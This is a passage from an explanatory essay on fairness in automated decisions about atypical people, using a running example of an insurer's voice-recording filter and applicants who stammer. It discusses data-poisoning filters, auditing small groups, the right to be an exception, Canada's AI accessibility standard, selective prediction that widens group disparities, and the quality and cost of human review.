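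RFC could also fail someone who is unusual within her own group. Xu and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped data, planted records have higher squared scores on average than genuine ones if they lie far enough from the group's centre. When there is one planted record for every ten genuine ones, the proof requires a distance of about 3.7 standard deviations. The calculation doesn't depend on the records being false, so if there is one disabled applicant who stammers for every ten who do not, and the timings of those who stammer differ that much from the rest, they will also get higher scores on average. The clean validation set could prevent their records from being deleted if it includes enough people who stammer.

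The method also requires a lot of computation. With two labels and two groups, it retrains the model eight times in every round, and with 50 groups it would need 200 retrainings per round. Xu and colleagues tested it only on simple linear models.

### Is it lawful to use group labels?

RFC uses each record's group label to select which records to delete, which may itself be disparate treatment. But a company that uses the labels only to compare Filter 1 with Filter 2, and then applies the chosen filter to everyone in the same way, has a much better defence than an employer that sets a different pass mark for each race.

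Black and colleagues consider whether even this comparison is unlawful after the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023. They argue that the Court objected to using race in decisions about individual applicants, which a developer does not do when comparing the overall effects of two models. They add that the constitutional clause in that case does not apply directly to private companies. Their argument fits with Ricci, which gave employers more freedom while they are still designing a test. But they accept that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. RFC falls between comparing models and training one to equalise selection rates, since it uses group labels to choose deletions but does not need them to judge a new applicant.

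The objection is weaker for disability, because the ADA does not let people without disabilities sue over better treatment of disabled people. Getting the labels is the harder problem, since the company is not allowed to ask applicants about disabilities before making an offer. It could instead pay people who stammer to make test recordings.

### Groups that are unknown or very small

A very small group can rarely prove a disparity in hiring, even if every member is rejected. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) confirms this with a different statistical test, which needs at least 35 group members to show a disparity when a system rejects 90% of all applicants.

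Filters are easier to audit because they usually reject few records. Suppose the company has ten minority recordings and Filter 1 removes three of them. If the filter removed minority recordings at the majority's rate of 2%, the chance of losing three or more would be less than one in 1,000. Ten recordings can be enough to reveal a large disparity if the auditor chose the group before looking at the results.

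An auditor who checks many groups needs to correct for disparities that appear by chance. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines such a correction with confidence intervals that assume no particular distribution. On COMPAS data, the method showed that an algorithm predicted reoffending unusually often for Black men under 25. Its guarantees hold only for large samples, so it would not help with a group of four.

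Incomplete group labels may do less damage than expected. When Tomar hid some or all of the labels from the methods under test, the audit recommended a different method in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels, a new random seed and a new sample changed the recommendation in 54%. But Tomar always used complete labels to judge the results, so the study does not show that an auditor could do without them.

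If nobody has recorded which applicants have a trait, the company can test the filter directly. It could take 100 recordings that passed the quality check, insert pauses with natural background noise, and resubmit them. If the check now rejects 90, the company knows the check will reject many people who pause, even if it doesn't know how many such people apply.

### Attacks that imitate or target a minority

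The best argument for Filter 1 is that if the company becomes more tolerant of long pauses, attackers can add long pauses to their files. If an attacker could make planted recordings indistinguishable from the minority's, Filter 1 would catch about 30 of 100 and Filter 2 about 8, so the difference of one percentage point holds only for the kind of attack that the company tested. But Filter 1 would still miss about 70. Against such an attacker, the company would do better to check where the files came from than to delete a third of its minority data.

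Data about small groups is also easier to corrupt, as *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023) confirms. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* describes a worst case in which no learning method can avoid some unfairness, and this minimum is inversely proportional to the size of the rarer group. It can be ten times as large for a group that makes up 2% of the data as for one that makes up 20%. An attacker can cause this unfairness while leaving the model's overall accuracy as high as possible, so the company may not notice.

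These results come from worst-case theory, and some defences hold up better in practice. Xu and colleagues designed an attack to evade RFC by keeping false records near the centre of their own group. With 15% false records, RFC's accuracy on the census data was still 80.2%, and the gap between women and men was 5.5 points, compared with 24 points without a defence.

Filtering can therefore protect a minority as well as harm it, and a company that switched off its filter for minority recordings would leave that group exposed to attack. Suppose an attacker labels all 100 planted recordings as coming from the minority, so that a third of the data attributed to the group is false. If the filters remove the same shares of genuine and planted recordings as before, Filter 1 leaves 140 genuine recordings and 5 planted ones, which is 3.4% false. Filter 2 leaves 184 genuine recordings and 6 planted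 ones, or 3.2% false. Even when the attack targets the minority, Filter 2 leaves the group with more data, and slightly cleaner data, than the stricter Filter 1.

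## What should happen to a person whom the system cannot place?

Even the better of the insurance company's two filters removed 16 of 200 minority recordings. If the company used that filter to check live applicants, those 16 people would need another way to get a decision. Most proposals involve a human reviewer, but they differ on when the reviewer should step in and who has to request the review.

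### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule learned from data fits a particular person, however accurate the rule is on average. Before using the rule to make a decision that could harm someone, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that she is an exception, with more care when the potential harm is more serious. If the harm could be severe, the decision-maker should start by presuming that she is an exception.

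They propose judging each decision by three factors. Harm is what the person stands to lose. Individualisation is how much relevant information about her the rule takes into account. Uncertainty is what remains unknown, either because the decision-maker lacks information (epistemic uncertainty) or because no information available at the time could settle the question (aleatoric uncertainty).

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 15%, and it estimates 20% for two applicants. The first resembles 5,000 past borrowers, of whom 1,000 defaulted. The second resembles only five, of whom one defaulted. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 21% for the first applicant and from under 1% to about 72% for the second. The lender cannot know whether either will repay, but it barely knows the second applicant's odds. If a refusal could mean losing a house,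 the lender should find out more about her before refusing.

Asking for more details doesn't always help. Cen and Raghavan point out that when a program predicts from similar past cases, each added feature leaves fewer cases that match. Ten extra yes-or-no questions would split 10,000 past borrowers into 1,024 groups, with fewer than ten people in each on average.

The insurance company did badly on individualisation because it had the applicant's answers and ignored them. But the right could entitle her at most to a proper assessment, not to the job. Cen and Raghavan want decision-makers to choose the less harmful outcome when uncertainty is too high, but in hiring every outcome harms somebody, since hiring her means turning away another candidate.

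A person would not have to prove that the rule was wrong about her to invoke the right. Such proof is often impossible because a company that rejects someone never sees how she would have worked. Cen and Raghavan imagine a rule that makes recommendations by flipping a coin. It will be right about some people, but no judge should use it to sentence anyone. Conversely, a careful decision can respect the right and still be mistaken. But nobody could cancel a decision just by calling herself an exception.

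They suggest a procedure for contesting decisions, modelled on the three steps of disparate impact law. The person first shows that the decision-maker did not properly consider harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. The person can still win by proposing a better way to make the decision that avoids both problems. The man who pauses to plan his sentences could use this procedure too.

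Cen and Raghavan say the right would shift the burden of proof towards decision-makers, but in this procedure the person has to make her case first. An applicant who knows only that her application is "incomplete" would struggle to do that. Cen and Raghavan also want decision-makers to justify a rule on all three factors before using it. The applicant would have a much better chance if the company had to show her that justification.

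### Canada's standard for people far from the average

In December 2025 Accessibility Standards Canada published CAN-ASC-6.2, a national standard on AI and disabled people. It defines statistical discrimination as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are outliers or far from the average in the data. The applicant who stammers experienced this harm, although the software had no record of any group she belonged to. Economists use the same term for judging someone by the average of her group when better information about her is missing, which is what happened to the women in Manhart, most of whom were not outliers.

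Above all, the standard requires organisations not to subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent alternative. The alternative must be comparable in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. The person can choose between a decision made without AI and one in which a human directly oversees the AI and verifies the result. Organisations must offer this choice to all their clients and employees, and to others the decisions affect, so nobody should need to disclose a disability to get it.

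Organisations must also report a system's performance for disabled people separately, keep a public register of harms and contested decisions, and stop using a system that no longer meets the criteria for accessibility or equity. If serious harm is possible, they may not delay protective measures on the grounds that nobody has measured the risk. This addresses Treviranus's worry that assessors dismiss some harms as anecdotal.

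One example in the standard concerns face data from 100,000 people, more than 90% of them without disabilities. An airline could use these data to help staff check passports, as long as staff can also identify passengers themselves without delay. A building's owner should not use the data to control a door if people have no other way to get in.

Accessibility Standards Canada published the standard for voluntary use and has no power to enforce it. The agency can recommend standards to the responsible minister, and a law or regulation could make this one mandatory. Unless that happens, the requirements worded with "shall" apply only to organisations that choose to comply.

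The committee accepted that testable, technically precise specifications make a standard easier to comply with, but it chose general requirements because disabled people's needs vary too much for one specification and AI changes too quickly. It expects more precise guidance to follow. Because the requirements are general, organisations can argue about what they mean. For example, the standard doesn't specify whether a human decision that takes two days is an equivalent alternative to a software decision that takes ten minutes.

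### How the Trust Meter handles an unfamiliar case

OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026) is guidance to help organisations follow the Canadian standard. It does not specify a meter or prescribe a particular technique. For systems that classify people, its main technical suggestion is to add a step that compares each new case with the examples the model learned from. If the case is very different, the system should send it for special handling, such as human review, before giving its own answer. The developer has to test the comparison on the kind of data the system will process in use, because a method that does well on a standard benchmark may fail elsewhere.

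The reviewer needs to know enough about unusual cases to judge them. OCAD University also recommends an appeals process, access to human help, and a record of which people the training data cover poorly. It warns that human decision-makers may also be biased against atypical cases, so an organisation should compare the risks of human and automated decisions before choosing between them.

The comparison step is an anomaly detector, and it could be the same program as the insurance company's quality check. The applicant's recording would get the same high score, but someone would then listen to it. Like other detectors, the comparison step could flag too many members of one small group and overlook another.

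Some exceptions don't look unusual. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 applicants with the same long pauses knew the answer but stammered. If such pauses are common in the training data, the comparison step will flag none of the 100, and the model will still misjudge the 10. Those 10 would have to rely on an appeal.

A model can also have high confidence in its classification of a case unlike any in its training data. *PairAudit* (2026) gives the example of a security system that classifies a new kind of attack as harmless activity. Reviewers who check only the system's least confident classifications will miss this error. But reviewers can check only a limited number of cases, so adding an unfamiliar one means dropping another.

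### When the system abstains

Many systems decide what to refer by the model's own confidence. In selective prediction, the model answers only if its confidence *s(x)* reaches a threshold *τ*, and otherwise it abstains. Two figures then matter for each group *g*:

$$\text{coverage}_g = P(s(X) \geq \tau \mid G = g)$$

$$\text{error}_g = P(\hat{Y} \neq Y \mid s(X) \geq \tau,\ G = g)$$

Coverage is the share of the group that gets an answer from the model, and the second figure is the error rate among those answers. The table gives an invented example.

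| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 |
| Correct if the model answers everyone | 810 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| Referred to a human | 180 (20%) | 40 (40%) |
| Correct among those it still answers | 700 of 720 (97%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |

When the model abstains on low-confidence cases, overall accuracy rises from 87% to 94%, but accuracy for the minority falls. This can happen when a model relies on a cue that works for the majority, such as short pauses, and makes high-confidence errors about people for whom the cue is misleading. Abstaining then removes many of the majority's errors but leaves most of the minority's.

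*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstaining can widen gaps in accuracy in this way. According to a later survey, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), the gap before a model abstains strongly indicates how large the gap will become. Engineers should therefore make accuracy more equal across groups before they let a model abstain, for example with distributionally robust training.

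A group's error rate can also look good because the model answers few of its members. If the model answered only five of the 100 minority members and got all five right, its error rate for that group would be zero. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) therefore reports the worst group's error rate together with the difference between overall coverage and the lowest coverage of any group. Limiting each group's error rate doesn't remove that difference. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own method will always give fewer answers to a group with a structurally high error rate.

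Rare cases often make up a disproportionate share of referrals. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three referral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer of two diagnoses made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods referred about 10% of all cases, they referred 38% to 48% of cases with the rarer diagnosis. These were medical categories, and results may differ for social groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that assessed students abstained at similar rates for female students, male students and those who gave no gender, ranging from 19% to 22% of cases. The rates varied more by age, at 15% to 18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22% to 29% in years 9 to 11.

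*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes abstaining only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction for a subgroup. If a subgroup is too small to provide much evidence, the method relies on evidence about the broader groups that contain it. This would spare small groups many referrals, but it would also judge people who stammer by the pattern for applicants in general, which may not fit them.

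### Whether reviewers get it right

Referring a case helps only if the reviewer does better than the model would have. Pesenti and colleagues found that the selection of cases can affect reviewers' accuracy. They asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images each as "smooth" or "non-smooth", using images that a referral method had passed to humans. Participants correctly classified 72% of smooth galaxies when these made up half the images, but 62% when they made up 90%. Participants also did worse on non-smooth galaxies when those made up 90%.

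The researchers suspect that people expected a mixture and grew uneasy about giving the same answer repeatedly, although their evidence for this is only exploratory. If nearly every recording referred at the insurance company comes from someone who stammers, a reviewer who expects a fair number of damaged files might similarly start rejecting good ones. A trained reviewer might do better, because the participants were not experts and nobody told them how the images were divided. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning reviewers that referred cases may be unevenly distributed.

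As another safeguard, OCAD University recommends slipping in artificial cases with known answers to check that reviewers are still paying attention. The company could include some damaged files among these, which would also make the mixture less one-sided.

Evidence from courts on letting people override an algorithm is discouraging. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm when deciding on bail. Most overrides were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups. A few judges outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, but there is no established way to identify such people in advance. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites the study but mistakenly presents it as evidence about lenders.

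Sargeant and colleagues also describe how referral can disadvantage applicants. If a lender's model abstains more often for groups with thin credit histories, members of those groups wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they get. The researchers argue that this could amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the lender applies the same threshold to everyone. They rely on legal analysis and earlier studies and do not measure the delays. But a delay could easily matter in hiring. If the insurance company fills its vacancies within two days and reviews take three, a referred applicant cannot get the job, even if the review is fair.

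They would prefer the lender to show the officer every prediction, with a warning when the model is uncertain. This keeps everyone in one process and preserves information that could help, and they think it would be easier to defend in court. They accept that nobody knows whether it leads to better decisions. An officer might take the warning as a reason to refuse someone the model had recommended despite some uncertainty.

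The law can also encourage token human reviews. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives people rights to contest certain significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A company might therefore employ someone to approve whatever the software recommends, then claim that those rights don't apply. Sargeant and colleagues suggest making reviewers record why they agreed or disagreed with the model.

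### Checking whether the features describe the person

*Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) starts earlier, with the information a system collects. In its six-step method, the organisation first asks people, or someone who knows them well, which of their characteristics matter for the decision. It measures how much the resulting lists differ and keeps the characteristics that enough people mention. It then sets the cut-off by weighing accuracy against how well the remaining features describe people, and publishes the results. Finally, it tells each new person how well the system's features describe her.

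If *dᵢ* is the list of characteristics that person *i* considers relevant and *x* is the list the system uses, the reported score is the share of her list that the system keeps:

$$\text{fit}_i = \frac{|x \cap d_i|}{|d_i|}$$

For example, one simulated person listed 29 characteristics and the system used 20 of them, for a score of 69%. The paper's formal definition also penalizes the system for any characteristics that the person did not list, but the published scores omit this penalty.

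Elstner and Potthast tested the method on 400 simulated people in four groups. They kept every characteristic that at least 2% of people (eight) had listed. The average score was 92%, but it was only 71% for the smallest group, about 5% of the population. Accuracy was 72%, compared with 69% when they kept every characteristic, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Of 100 simulated newcomers, 79 listed something that nobody in the original population had mentioned. Two newcomers, both from the smallest group, scored below 75%. Elstner and Potthast suggest sending such people to a human reviewer.

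The score could reveal that a system never collected the information that matters most in someone's case, a problem that ordinary accuracy figures miss. But a high score doesn't mean the system uses the information correctly. A hiring model could record that an applicant stammers and mark her down for it. The method also depends on people knowing what is relevant and being able to explain it, and Elstner and Potthast acknowledge that some groups may find this harder than others. They have not yet tested the method on real people.

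### What individual attention costs

Suppose the insurance company has 100,000 applicants, refers 5% of them, and spends ten minutes listening to each recording. That would take about 830 hours and, at $30 an hour, cost $25,000, or 25 cents per applicant. A benefits agency that spends five hours investigating each case would need 25,000 hours for the same number of referrals. Cost is therefore a weak objection to a quick second look, but a much stronger one to a full investigation of everyone who seems unusual.

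Different reviewers may also treat the same applicant differently. The company could reject a referred applicant only if two reviewers independently decide to. If each wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants at random, the two together would reject 4%. Using two reviewers would cost more and let through more unsuitable applicants, and it would not help applicants who stammer if both reviewers were prejudiced against them.

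Some people will falsely claim to be exceptions. This matters little if the alternative is just as demanding. An applicant who pretends to stammer to have a person listen to her answers gains nothing if the answers are bad, though she takes up a reviewer's time. The risk is greater where a check exists to stop fraud. If a bank exempts anyone who claims to be unable to blink, a thief will make the same claim, so the bank needs another secure check, such as a visit to a branch.

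The hardest objection concerns privacy. Cen and Raghavan's framework favours rules that use more relevant information. Elstner and Potthast would ask people to describe themselves in detail, but warn that organisations could misuse sensitive details and thieves could steal them. Removing names may not be enough, because disabled people's records are often distinctive enough to identify them, as the Canadian standard notes. Even a referral may reveal something about a person. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that patterns of referral in lending could disclose demographic information.

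How much privacy a person loses depends on what the decision-maker already has. The insurance company can assess the applicant from the recording it holds, without learning why she pauses. The lender with only five similar past borrowers has nothing comparable. It would have to ask the second applicant for more records than it asks of the first, so she would give up more privacy to be considered for the same loan.
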